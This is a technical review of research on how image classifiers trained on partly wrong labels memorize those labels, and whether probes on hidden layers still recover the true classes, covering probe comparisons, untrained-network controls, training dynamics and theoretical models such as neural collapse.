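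VeLPIC (Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier) is a linear counterpart to MASC that keeps only the top principal component of each class. PCA leaves the sign of this component arbitrary, so VeLPIC chooses the sign that makes the class's average projection positive. MASC doesn't need this step because it squares the projections. VeLPIC then predicts the class with the largest x·v, where x is the layer's activation vector and v is the class direction.

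Some simple algebra suggests why a probe like this can tolerate so many wrong labels. Suppose that training has not moved the mislabelled pictures, so that their features look like those of any other member of their true class. With a corruption degree p and equally common classes, the average feature vector of everything labelled "cat" is

(1 − p)μ_cat + p μ_all

where μ_cat is the average over real cats and μ_all is the average over all pictures. If we subtract the corresponding average for "dog", the second term cancels and leaves (1 − p)(μ_cat − μ_dog). At 80% corruption, the difference between the two averages is a fifth as long as it would be with correct labels, but it points the same way. A probe that compares averages can still tell new cats from new dogs if it has enough pictures to average out the scatter. At 100% corruption the difference vanishes, which fits the failure of probes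 fitted to given labels in that case.

Most of the layers that Ketha and Ramaswamy probe have no negative feature values, so the top component VeLPIC uses for each class should usually lie close to the class's average, even though VeLPIC doesn't compute averages. The nearest-class-mean probe, which uses the averages themselves, was generally the best of the simple probes on their convolutional networks.

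VeLPIC often did better than MASC on new pictures, especially at high corruption degrees. In the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, MASC did well only in the earlier tested layers, while VeLPIC reached comparable accuracy in later ones as well. A linear classifier can therefore use much of the information. In the last hidden layer, the network's own final classifier can use it too, if VeLPIC's directions replace its weights. The main exception is ResNet-18, where VeLPIC did substantially worse than MASC in two early layers, the ones where MASC did best. This doesn't rule out that another linear probe could do better there.

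Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, did worse than VeLPIC in most layers, and almost always did worse late in training at high corruption degrees. In many networks, its accuracy in at least one layer closely followed the network's own, including the decline. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression suffers because it minimizes a loss on the wrong labels, much as the network did. Given enough features, it can lower that loss by fitting individual mistakes. Whether MASC or logistic regression did better depended on the network and the layer.

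In the first of the two papers, Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried two classical statistical classifiers and a vote among five neighbours. They describe the accuracies of all the probes as broadly comparable. Five neighbours is very few for such noisy labels. At 80% corruption with ten classes, the vote gives the right answer only about 42% of the time, even if all five neighbours belong to the right class and their labels are independent draws, so a low score at that noise level would not be evidence that the features are poor.

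### The same probes on untrained networks

Even random weights can preserve much of the information in a picture, so Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran MASC on untrained networks. The output of such a network is at chance, but MASC classified new pictures well above chance. At corruption degrees above 20%, it also did better than the output of the fully trained network.

A probe that beats the trained network's output is therefore only weak evidence that training built useful features. A fairer test compares the same probe on the trained and untrained networks. The probe was usually more accurate on the trained network in at least one layer, which suggests that training on partly wrong labels improved the features. With MASC fitted to the true labels, the trained network did better in at least one layer in every case that Ketha and Ramaswamy tested.

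For the fully connected network on MNIST at 80% corruption, however, MASC fitted to the given labels did better on the untrained network than on the trained one, so the rise from 32% to 83% doesn't show that training created the features behind it. In the follow-up paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy found the same for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption, and for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% and 80%. VeLPIC did better on the untrained network in only one case, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80%, so training did add something to the MNIST network that VeLPIC could detect but MASC couldn't.

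The ResNet-18 results need the most caution. Two of the network's early layers have 16,384 features each, more than five times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture. At high corruption degrees, MASC was more accurate on these layers before any training than the network's output was at its best point during training. During training, MASC's accuracy stayed flat at one of the layers and rose only slightly at the other. These layers may just preserve the picture in a form that MASC can classify. If training barely changed them in ways that affect the probe, it is less surprising that training on wrong labels did not destroy this information. In the network's later layers, none of the three probes in the follow-up paper did better than the network's output. This agrees with the neighbour votes and class centres, which put mislabelled pictures with their given class by the end of the network.

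Neither paper runs the untrained-network control on the mislabelled training pictures. MASC might also recover the true classes of many mislabelled MNIST digits from an untrained convolutional network, since that network's features cannot depend on the labels. The recovery rates of 91% and 79% at 40% corruption show that the true class remained readable after memorization, but not how much of that information came from training.

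### When the architecture suits the task

Whether a network learns good features from wrong labels may depend on how well its architecture suits the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Labels Can Induce Good Representations*, call an architecture suitable if it does well on new examples after training on correct labels. They trained networks on noisy labels, froze the earlier layers and replaced the final layers with a linear model fitted to a small set of correctly labelled examples. If accuracy rose sharply, the frozen features must have separated the classes better than the original output did.

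On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the new final layer helped convolutional networks much more than fully connected ones, which are poorly suited to photographs. Li and colleagues then changed the task to give the fully connected network the advantage. They marked each CIFAR-10 picture with a coloured pixel and used the pixel's position as the class. With correct labels, fully connected networks learned this task from far fewer examples than convolutional ones. When fully connected networks were trained on noisy labels, the new final layer raised their accuracy to nearly 100%, even if the wrong labels followed a systematic pattern. The convolutional networks' features were useful only when the noise was not too high.

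The wrong labels can also be easier to learn than the right ones. In experiments on graphs (sets of points joined by links), Li and colleagues replaced some labels with a different property of the same graph. Using correct labels for 10% of the data, they reduced the error about 1,000-fold for an architecture that could learn the right property but lacked the information that the wrong one depends on. The same procedure barely helped an architecture for which the wrong property was easier to learn.

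The type of label noise matters when interpreting Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100. One of their largest gains came after they changed 80% of the labels to the next class in the list and trained with DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious labels as missing. The network got only 0.2% of new pictures right, but a new final layer fitted to 50 correctly labelled pictures per class raised this to 76.1%. Most pictures of each class had carried the same wrong label, so the network had probably learned to separate the classes under the wrong names, and the new layer mostly renamed them. When the wrong labels were spread over all classes at a noise level of 90%, accuracy rose only from 31.0% to 37.6%.

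These image results don't give a recovery rate, because they measure accuracy on new pictures and DivideMix is designed to prevent memorization. A network's suitability for the task doesn't seem to predict its recovery rate either. ResNet-18 was the most accurate of Ketha and Ramaswamy's three networks when trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, at 80.0%, compared with 75.0% for the convolutional network. But in Gu and colleagues' experiments, the neighbour vote recovered the true class for none of the mislabelled pictures in wide ResNet-18s and for about 60% in a plainer convolutional network.

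### Where in the network the damage occurs

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared layers without fitting a probe. Their measure, information imbalance, tests whether pictures that are neighbours in one feature space A are also neighbours in another space B. For each picture, they find its nearest neighbour in A and look up that neighbour's rank in B, counting from 0 for the closest. They then calculate

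Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B)

for N pictures. A value near 0 means that neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that the two spaces are unrelated. With 2,000 pictures, an average rank of 100 gives 0.1. The measure can differ between the two directions, so it can show that one space contains more information about the other than the reverse.

Umar and colleagues used fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, and the same family of convolutional networks as Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer arranged test pictures almost identically whether the training labels were correct or moderately noisy. The class scores were much more sensitive to noise. With correct labels, pictures that were neighbours in the last hidden layer were mostly still neighbours in the scores, especially on MNIST. This was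 much less common with noisy labels, and became rarer as noise increased. Umar and colleagues conclude that information is lost mainly in the step from the last hidden layer to the class scores.

In networks too narrow to fit all the training labels, some label noise made the hidden features slightly more informative than those learned from correct labels. In slightly wider networks, noise made the features less informative, but this difference faded as width increased further.

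Umar and colleagues suggest that very wide networks may also agree because both hidden layers come to resemble random features, the output of a layer whose weights never change. If so, wrong labels do little damage because training of any kind barely changes the layer. Distances can also fail to show a real change if the network stores the wrong labels along faint directions that only the final classifier picks up.

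In Umar and colleagues' MNIST networks, features learned from completely random labels contained less information than random features, and a classifier fitted to the learned features with the true labels did worse on new digits. This seems to conflict with Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding that MASC with true labels does better on trained networks than on untrained ones. The results may differ because Umar and colleagues tested a network with a single hidden layer, whereas Ketha and Ramaswamy could pick the best of several layers.

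Umar and colleagues' comparison also concerns test pictures, which the network never memorized. In the same family of convolutional networks, Gu and colleagues' neighbour vote at the last hidden layer gave the true class for only about 60% of mislabelled training pictures. The hidden layers may therefore process new pictures almost normally and still move a substantial share of the mislabelled ones away from their true class. In ResNet-18, most of the mislabelled pictures had moved to their given class before the final classifier.

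In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) locate this change for a single picture by taking a neighbour vote at every layer and comparing it with the network's output. The picture's prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote agrees with the output. If the vote for the mislabelled cat is "cat" at the first five layers and "dog", the memorized label, from the sixth onwards, its prediction depth is six.

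Prediction depth alone doesn't show how the earlier layers voted. A picture of a cat whose votes begin with "frog" and switch to "dog" at the sixth layer has the same prediction depth, although no layer gave its true class. A researcher would need the votes themselves to calculate a recovery rate for each layer. Baldock and colleagues also found that networks tend to learn pictures with a greater prediction depth later in training.

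## How long the true class stays readable during training

Most of the probe results so far come from networks that had finished training. If a probe is more accurate than the output of such a network, the hidden layers may have retained information the output lost, or they may have kept improving while the output got worse. In their second paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted probes at checkpoints throughout training, which helps distinguish these two explanations.

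### Probe accuracy from the first epoch to the last

They report results for each network before training, after every second epoch up to epoch 20, and then every five epochs (every ten for AlexNet). At each checkpoint they fitted a new probe to the given labels of the training pictures and scored it on new pictures with correct labels. As before, they stopped training at 99–100% accuracy on the given labels or after 500 epochs.

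When some but not all of the labels are corrupted, the output's accuracy on new pictures rises to an early peak and then falls steeply. In most of the networks, MASC's accuracy is about the same as the output's until that peak. After it, MASC's accuracy in the best layers usually falls less and levels off higher. In the fully connected network trained on MNIST with 80% of the labels corrupted, for example, the output's accuracy fell from over 90% to 32%, while MASC's ended at 83%.

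The gap therefore opens mainly because the output gets worse, not because the hidden layers keep improving. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the same mechanisms may drive the early rise in both curves. They don't know why the curves separate later.

This pattern holds for the best layers, but in some others MASC ends up less accurate than the network's output. The best layers tend to be those with the most features, except in the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at lower corruption degrees.

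In ResNet-18, by contrast, MASC's accuracy improves more slowly than the output's over the first epochs. In the two early layers with 16,384 features, it starts high and barely changes, so these flat curves don't show that a learned feature survived.

### How the choice of probe changes the decline

Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated the measurements with VeLPIC and with logistic regression, which they trained for 20 epochs at each checkpoint. In most networks, logistic regression declined along with the output in some layers. In many other layers it levelled off, but lower than MASC and VeLPIC, and VeLPIC often levelled off well above MASC. Someone using only logistic regression could conclude that the true class fades from a layer as the network memorizes, while VeLPIC might show that most of it is still there.

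Ketha and Ramaswamy speculate that logistic regression scores lower because it minimizes a loss on the wrong labels. This could also explain why its scores decline over time. As a network memorizes, it has to make the wrong labels easier to read from its last hidden layer, because its own final classifier reads them there. A logistic regression fitted to that layer can then learn the same wrong labels, so its scores could fall even if the true class stayed readable. Alternatively, the features may grow larger during training, so that 20 epochs at a fixed learning rate fit the given labels more closely at later checkpoints. Fitting logistic regression to the true labels at every checkpoint would help show whether the scores fall because the layer loses information about the true class or because the probe learns the wrong labels.

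MASC did better than VeLPIC in the later layers of the fully connected networks and in the early tested layers of the convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These are mostly the wider layers, as are the two early ResNet-18 layers where MASC had its largest advantage. But VeLPIC beat MASC in the widest layer of the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, so width can't be the whole explanation.

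ResNet-18 is an exception here too. Its logistic regression curves didn't follow the output as they did elsewhere, and at 20% corruption logistic regression did better than VeLPIC in most layers. With high label noise, VeLPIC overtook MASC in the later layers late in training, but it did not overtake the output.

### Training with dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to rely on any particular unit. This might discourage the network from memorizing individual wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this in preliminary experiments with 20% dropout, applied after every fully connected layer of the convolutional networks and before the final classifier of ResNet-18.

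Dropout made little difference to VeLPIC's curves, or to MASC's in ResNet-18. But in the later layers of the convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, MASC no longer followed the output in the early epochs. Its accuracy usually dipped and then rose to a peak. VeLPIC's accuracy didn't dip in these networks, so the information was probably present throughout, in a form that MASC used less well. The experiments don't rule out an effect from stronger dropout, or from dropout in the convolutional layers.

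### The mislabelled pictures during training

All of these curves are for new pictures. For the mislabelled training pictures, Ketha and Ramaswamy's first paper gives recovery rates only at the end of training. At that point, with 40% corruption, MASC did almost equally well on mislabelled and new pictures in the convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, so the curve for new pictures is probably a fair guide to the mislabelled ones too. In the fully connected network trained on MNIST, it did about 58 points worse on the mislabelled digits than on new ones.

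The MNIST gap may have opened during memorization. Networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they fit wrong labels, as Baygorrea and Gomes note, so MASC may have done about equally well on new and mislabelled digits early in training. If so, its recovery rate on the mislabelled digits must later have fallen much further than its accuracy on new ones. But some of the gap could have existed from the start, because MASC's subspaces include the mislabelled pictures under their wrong labels. Testing MASC on the mislabelled digits at an early checkpoint would show which explanation is right.

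In their second paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy indirectly tracked whether the true class stayed readable for the training pictures. At each checkpoint, they replaced the final classifier's weights with VeLPIC's directions and measured how often the edited network's predictions matched the given labels. In some networks, agreement levelled off close to the share of labels that were correct, while the unedited network went on to fit nearly all the given labels.

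A probe that gave every picture its true class would produce exactly this level of agreement, but so could a less accurate one. Let A be the share of correctly labelled pictures that the probe gets right, and m the share of mislabelled pictures to which it gives the wrong given label. Then

agreement = (1 − r)A + rm

where r is the share of labels that are wrong. If agreement equals 1 − r, it follows that m = (1 − r)(1 − A)/r. At a corruption degree of 40% with ten classes, r is 36%. A probe that is right about 90% of the correctly labelled pictures would then repeat the wrong label for 18% of the mislabelled ones. The other 82% would get either their true class or a third class, so 82% is the highest possible recovery rate and not an estimate of it. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If agreement were five points higher, the probe would repeat 32% of the wrong labels.

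The result still suggests that, in those networks, one direction per class does not reproduce most of the wrong labels, even late in training. MASC uses many directions per class, so it can fit individual pictures much more closely.

In *Towards Harnessing Feature Embedding for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 45% asymmetric noise, in which wrong labels concentrate on particular pairs of classes. After 30 epochs, they plotted the last hidden layer with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Training pictures of the same true class formed clusters, although the output was already wrong for some of them. During training, they also spread the given labels among neighbours in feature space and compared the resulting labels with the network's predictions.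 They concluded that the features are more robust than the output early in training.

The comparison covers all the training pictures, so it doesn't give a recovery rate. By the time training converged, the network often gave different labels to pictures of the same true class. This kind of noise also makes a neighbour vote easier to overturn. If 45% of the cats are labelled "dog", a mislabelled cat loses the expected vote once about 9% of its neighbours are other mislabelled cats that training has pulled close to it. With uniform noise at a corruption degree of 40%, the threshold was 37.5%. A vote that works at epoch 30 could therefore fail later if the mislabelled cats cluster even slightly.

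### Epochs and the progress of memorization

It is hard to tell from the epoch number how much a network has memorized. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, and it memorized the mislabelled pictures between epochs 10 and 30. For most of that period, the average gradient on the mislabelled pictures pointed nearly opposite to the average gradient on the correctly labelled ones, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer. Weight changes that helped fit the wrong labels therefore tended to worsen the fit to the right ones.

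This suggests that memorization pushes the hidden features to change throughout the network, but it doesn't show how much they change. Maini and colleagues found that the total gradient was much smaller than either of its two parts, so the parts must have nearly canceled. That could happen even if the features barely moved.

In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 took much longer to memorize the same kind of data. The study followed a fixed set of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 400 from each true class, at label corruption levels of 25% and 50%. At epoch 50, the network predicted the wrong given label for only 7–11% of the mislabelled pictures and still predicted the true class for 71–79%. The study used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and a learning rate that fell over time. Either may have slowed memorization,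 although the two studies also differ in architecture and amount of noise.

Sun and colleagues tested whether wrong labels change the shape of the features at the penultimate layer. They treated the features as a cloud of points and joined every pair closer than some distance. As this distance grows, the joined points form loops, which later fill in. A loop's lifetime is the range of distances over which it stays open, and the sum of these lifetimes measures how much loop structure the cloud has. They compared 300 mislabelled pictures with 300 correctly labelled ones in each network, using eight training runs at each corruption degree.

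No difference was found at epoch 10, but by epoch 50 the total lifetime of the loops was 1.29 times as high for the mislabelled pictures at 25% corruption and 1.37 times as high at 50%. Simply enlarging a cloud lengthens every loop's lifetime. Dividing the total by a measure that grows at the same rate reduced the ratios to 1.23 and 1.28, so a difference in scale can't explain the whole effect.

The features of mislabelled pictures thus differ as a group before the network has memorized most of them. But the output still gave the true class for most of these pictures, so the result can't show that the true class stays readable after memorization. Loop lifetimes also don't identify which class a picture's features are closest to. The difference may come from simpler properties of the features, because it disappeared when Sun and colleagues measured each group against random points with the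 same class averages and spreads. The groups were the same size but had different mixes of classes.

Sun and colleagues also tried dropout. Averaged over noise levels, it lowered total loop lifetime at epoch 50 only from 357.0 to 351.9 and test accuracy only from 52.5% to 52.3%. Its effect on the probes was also small.

### What happens if training continues

Ketha and Ramaswamy's curves show that the features still separated new pictures by true class when training stopped. The curves don't show whether this would last with longer training, because training ended at or soon after 99–100% accuracy on the given labels. Some wrong labels may not have been memorized by then. At a corruption degree of 20% with ten classes, 18% of the labels are wrong, so a network that fits 99% of all labels could still have failed to memorize up to 5.6% of the wrong ones.

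A plateau is also weak evidence that the curve will stay flat. As the network becomes confident in the given labels, the difference p − y that drives training shrinks. For the given label, it is −0.9 when the network assigns that label a probability of 10% and −0.01 when the probability is 99%. With SGD, the updates shrink along with the gradients, so features that are still changing can look stable over a few dozen epochs. Adam rescales its updates, so they shrink less. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained their convolutional networks with Adam and their fully connected networks and ResNet-18 with SGD, so the plateaus in the convolutional networks may be somewhat more informative.

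Sharon and Dar trained for much longer, usually 4,000 epochs, including on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They compared each layer with itself at different epochs using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two sets of features arrange the same pictures similarly. After a ResNet-18 trained with Adam had fitted its labels, its first layer became more similar to a layer with random weights than to itself at the epochs when the network did best on new pictures. This happened only in sufficiently wide networks, and it did not happen with SGD or with most of Adam's rescaling switched off.

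Sharon and Dar also fitted linear probes to the layers and compared which class the probes chose across the input space. By that measure too, the first layer temporarily moved back towards its random state, but by the end of training it could differ again. Features can therefore change direction long after Ketha and Ramaswamy stopped. Such a change does not necessarily make the true class harder to read, since probes on untrained networks also do well above chance. Sharon and Dar did not measure how well a probe could recover the true class of mislabelled pictures.

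The architecture also affects these changes. Features changed at different times in different layers of ResNet-18, but more abruptly and at about the same time in all layers of a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers, so the gradual separation of probe and output in their networks may not occur in transformers.

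## What mathematical models of training predict

In a simplified model of a network, researchers can prove what happens by the end of training, which experiments may not reach. Two such models make opposite predictions about the cat photograph labelled "dog". In one, the network keeps its response to cats and adds a stronger response to the details of this photograph. In the other, the last hidden layer ends up responding to the photograph exactly as it does to every other picture labelled "dog".

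### Class signals and individual noise

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a task with two classes, say cats and dogs. Each input has two patches, in random order. One holds the class signal, a fixed vector μ for every cat and −μ for every dog. The other holds a noise pattern, a random vector that differs from example to example and is unrelated to the class. The noise pattern represents individual details, such as the background of a photograph. Separately, each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half.

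The network has one hidden layer, with a group of cat neurons and a group of dog neurons. Each neuron applies the same weights to both patches, sets negative results to zero and adds up the two responses. The output is

f = average response of cat neurons − average response of dog neurons

and the network predicts "cat" when f is positive. Training adjusts only the hidden layer's weights, using the two-class version of the cross-entropy loss.

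The proof assumes that the initial weights and the learning rate are small. It also assumes that the patches have far more dimensions than there are training examples, so that any two noise patterns barely overlap and the network can memorize one without disturbing the others. Finally, it assumes that the signal's total influence on the weights is similar in size to that of a single noise pattern. The signal's influence grows with n‖μ‖² because all n examples share it. A noise pattern influences the weights through only one example, in proportion to its squared length, which is about σ²d for a patch with d dimensions and noise of standard deviation σ.

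Training then has two stages. At the end of the first, the network responds more strongly to the signal than to any noise pattern, and it predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the loss approaches zero. The network still classifies the correctly labelled examples correctly, but for some of the mislabelled ones, its response to the noise pattern overtakes its response to the signal, and its output switches to the wrong label.

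### The margin of a mislabelled example

To see how this happens, let S be the average response to the signal and N the average response to one example's noise pattern. When the network processes the cat labelled "dog", the cat neurons respond to the signal with strength S. The dog neurons have learned the opposite signal, so their result is negative and becomes zero. The noise patch has the reverse effect. Training has to produce "dog" for this picture, so it strengthens the dog neurons' response to the picture's noise pattern, while the cat neurons barely respond to it. The output is therefore f ≈ S − N, and the margin in favour of the given label is

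margin of a mislabelled example ≈ N − S

For a correctly labelled cat, both responses favour "cat", so the margin is about S + N.

Suppose that S is 2 and N is 0.5 early in training. The margin of the mislabelled cat is −1.5, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 82%. If N later grows to 5 while S stays at 2, the margin is 3 and the network gives "dog" a probability of 95%. The signal still contributes 2 points towards "cat", but the noise now outweighs it.

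The noise response catches up because an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin). In the early case, this is 0.82 for the mislabelled cat and 0.08 for a correctly labelled one with the same S and N, so the mislabelled cat has about 11 times as much influence. Mislabelled examples push S down, while correctly labelled ones push it up. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the downward push is larger at this point (0.16 against 0.06), so S shrinks for a while. As S shrinks, the wrong labels become easier to fit and the correct ones harder, which shifts influence back to the correctly labelled majority. The proof shows that S never falls to zero.

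### What follows for probes

The theorem is about the network's output. It guarantees that the network memorizes some constant share of the mislabelled examples, and the low loss implies that it fits nearly all of them if training continues long enough. An example has a loss of at least 0.69 if the network's prediction differs from the given label, so when the average loss is 0.01, this can be true of at most 1.4% of the training set.

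That a probe could recover the true class is an inference, and it depends on what the probe can see. If the probe sees the responses to the two patches separately, one of them is the same as for any other cat, however strong the other is. A suitable probe could use it. But the network adds the two responses together, and the sums are harder to read. Suppose that N is 1 for correctly labelled examples and 5 for mislabelled ones, with S still at 2. The average responses are then:

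| Example | Cat neurons | Dog neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | 3 | 0 |
| Dog labelled "dog" | 0 | 3 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 2 | 5 |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 5 | 2 |

If we plot these pairs as points, the cat labelled "dog" is 2.8 units from the correctly labelled dogs and 5.1 from the correctly labelled cats. A vote among correctly labelled neighbours would therefore give "dog", even though the response to the cat signal is intact. A linear probe on these two numbers can't classify all four groups correctly either, because the line joining the two groups of cats crosses the line joining the two groups of dogs, but a probe with curved boundaries could. The same surviving signal can therefore give a recovery rate of zero with one probe and 100% with another.

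In the theorem, test error stays above a fixed level at the end of training, but the test examples reuse noise patterns from the training set, with fresh noise added. A new noise pattern would barely overlap with the memorized ones, so the signal should usually decide the output. The model therefore explains a loss of accuracy on new pictures only if they share individual details with the training pictures.

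The accompanying experiments agree with the two stages. In one, a VGG network (a plain convolutional architecture) learned to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels first fell and then rose to 100%. SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but at epochs 81 and 121 it highlighted scattered background details. SHAP explains the output, so its results don't show whether the hidden layers still responded to the wings.

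Memorization in models of this kind seems to depend on the wrong label staying the same throughout training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) studies training that keeps randomly flipping labels. Under this training, the model's response to the noise patterns stops growing and fluctuates within a fixed range, while its response to the signal continues to grow and eventually dominates.

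### Why complete collapse erases the true class

Work on neural collapse predicts the opposite. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), where the penultimate-layer features of examples with the same label tend to gather around one point late in training.

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a simple model to explain this. It replaces all the layers before the final classifier with a free choice, so each training example can have any feature vector at all. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, analyse a version in which training minimizes the average loss plus penalties on large features and large classifier weights. For a given final classifier W, the part that depends on one example's features h is

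loss(Wh, given label) + λ‖h‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The picture itself appears nowhere in this expression, and neither does its true class. A cat labelled "dog" and a real dog labelled "dog" therefore have exactly the same expression to minimize. As a function of h it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so the best features for the two pictures are identical. The same holds for every other picture labelled "dog". Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, if features can't be negative and the penalties are small enough, the points for the different labels lie at equal distances from the origin and at right angles to each other.

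Every picture labelled "dog" then has the same feature values, so any probe, however powerful, must give all of them the same answer. With ten classes and a corruption degree of 40%, 64% of these pictures are dogs and 4% belong to each of the other classes, so the best answer is "dog". The probe is right about 64% of the training pictures, and its recovery rate is zero. The features contain only as much information about the true class as the given label does.

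This argument covers only the training examples and the penultimate layer. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran show that the features of new pictures need not collapse when those of the training pictures do. In several of their settings, stronger collapse on the training set was associated with worse performance on new data.

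### Limiting where the network can put an example

Real networks can't place each picture wherever they like, because they compute features from pixels and similar pictures tend to get similar features. Nguyen and colleagues add this restriction in their memorization-dilation model, which has two classes. They assume that moving mislabelled cats away from the other cats also spreads out the features of correctly labelled pictures, which they call dilation. If u is the position of the cats labelled "dog", the constraint is

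η‖u − h_cat‖ ≤ C r / ‖h_cat − h_dog‖

Here h_cat and h_dog are the class centres, η is the noise level, r is the spread of the correctly labelled pictures and C is a constant that reflects how flexible the network is. If the centres are one unit apart, η is 0.1 and C is 0.5, moving the mislabelled cats all the way to the dogs requires a spread of at least 0.2, and moving them halfway requires at least 0.1. Moving the mislabelled cats closer to the dogs lowers their loss, but the larger spread this requires raises the loss on all the other pictures, so the best solution is a compromise.

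The final classifier's boundary lies halfway between the cat and dog centres. Once the network has memorized the cats mislabelled as dogs, their features are therefore closer to the dog centre, and a rule that picks the nearest class centre would classify them all as dogs. But their features may not reach the dog centre, and a probe could detect the remaining gap.

Nguyen and colleagues based the constraint on experiments with two classes at a time from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 units and then a feature layer of two units. They measured how far each mislabelled training picture lay from the average of new pictures of its true class, and how spread out the new pictures were relative to the distance between classes. With cross-entropy loss, the square root of the spread measure rose roughly linearly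 with the total distance, as long as that distance was not too large. They found similar but less regular trends with up to ten classes.

Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a slightly less certain label, followed the same line but moved the mislabelled pictures less. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their model predicts less dilation with label smoothing when the noise is low. In separate tests on CIFAR-10 at a corruption degree of 30%, label smoothing raised ResNet-18's accuracy on new pictures from 52.5% to 55.3%.

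These experiments show that mislabelled pictures move away from their true class, but the total distance doesn't tell us how often that class can be recovered. A layer with only two features also can't hold much extra information about the true class, so a wider layer may keep more than these results suggest. Under the constraint, results for mislabelled and new pictures get worse together. That fits poorly with Ketha and Ramaswamy's fully connected MNIST network, where a probe did well on new digits but badly on the memorized ones.

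### How complete collapse is in trained networks

Features can collapse around wrong labels. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels separated their features according to those labels. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) found the same at the penultimate layer of convolutional networks trained with partly random labels.

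For each earlier layer, they also checked how often a training picture was closest to the centre of its given class, and recorded the first layer where this reached 99%. In a network with ten such layers trained on MNIST, this was layer 5 with correct labels and layer 10 when 2% of the labels were random. A layer that kept all the mislabelled digits with their true class would misplace nearly 2% of the training set by this measure and miss the 99% mark, so many of these digits probably joined their given class only near the end of the network. On new pictures, the class centres in intermediate layers also tended to be less affected by wrong labels than the network's output was.

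Even at the penultimate layer, a tight cluster of features can preserve differences between classes that share a label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its features appeared to have collapsed. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes, and these remained visible after 1,000 epochs. The researchers found the smaller clusters with an algorithm that did not use the original labels, then fitted a linear probe to the result. The probe reached 93% accuracy on new pictures across all ten classes.

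Merged labels are still correct, however, and the network never had to separate two pictures of the same class. Another of their experiments comes closer to memorizing wrong labels. They split each class at random into two labels, so the network could fit the training set only by memorizing which label each picture had. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less clearly than before. Even in this experiment, no picture shared a label with pictures of another class.

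Yang and colleagues saw the smaller clusters in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks. When they trained on the natural groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, while buses stayed separate. If the same holds for wrong labels, a cat labelled "dog" may be harder to recover than a truck labelled "dog".

There is less evidence about the mislabelled pictures themselves. *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (2026), a preprint, reports that they stay scattered outside the class clusters while the correctly labelled ones collapse. This contradicts the prediction that features collapse to a single point, but scattered features don't necessarily reveal the true class.

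### A measurement that would separate the two accounts

The two accounts differ mainly in how they constrain the network. In the signal-and-noise model, the network computes features from the input and is trained by gradient descent for a limited time, without a penalty on the weights. The unconstrained model ignores the input and describes the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't show that a real network reaches that loss or how long that would take. Ignoring the input is most plausible for the last hidden layer of a very flexible network and least plausible for early layers.

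Most existing measurements can't distinguish between the two accounts. Both predict that the network will output the wrong label. Fan and Li found that nearly all mislabelled pictures were closer to their given class by ResNet-18's last stage, but this also fits both accounts, because the cat in the table above would count as flipped too. Ketha and Ramaswamy observed their probe plateaus on new pictures, which the collapse argument doesn't cover.

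A better test would use only memorized pictures that share the same wrong label. In CIFAR-10 at a corruption degree of 40%, about 1,800 pictures labelled "dog" belong to the other nine classes, about 200 from each. A researcher could train a probe to predict the true class from the penultimate-layer features of half these pictures, then test it on the other half. If collapse is complete, the probe's accuracy will be at chance, about 11%. If the class signal survives, mislabelled cats will still activate the cat neurons and mislabelled trucks will still activate the truck neurons, so even a linear probe should do much better. Leaving out correctly labelled dogs and pictures with other labels also avoids the crossed arrangement that made the linear probe fail in the two-class example.

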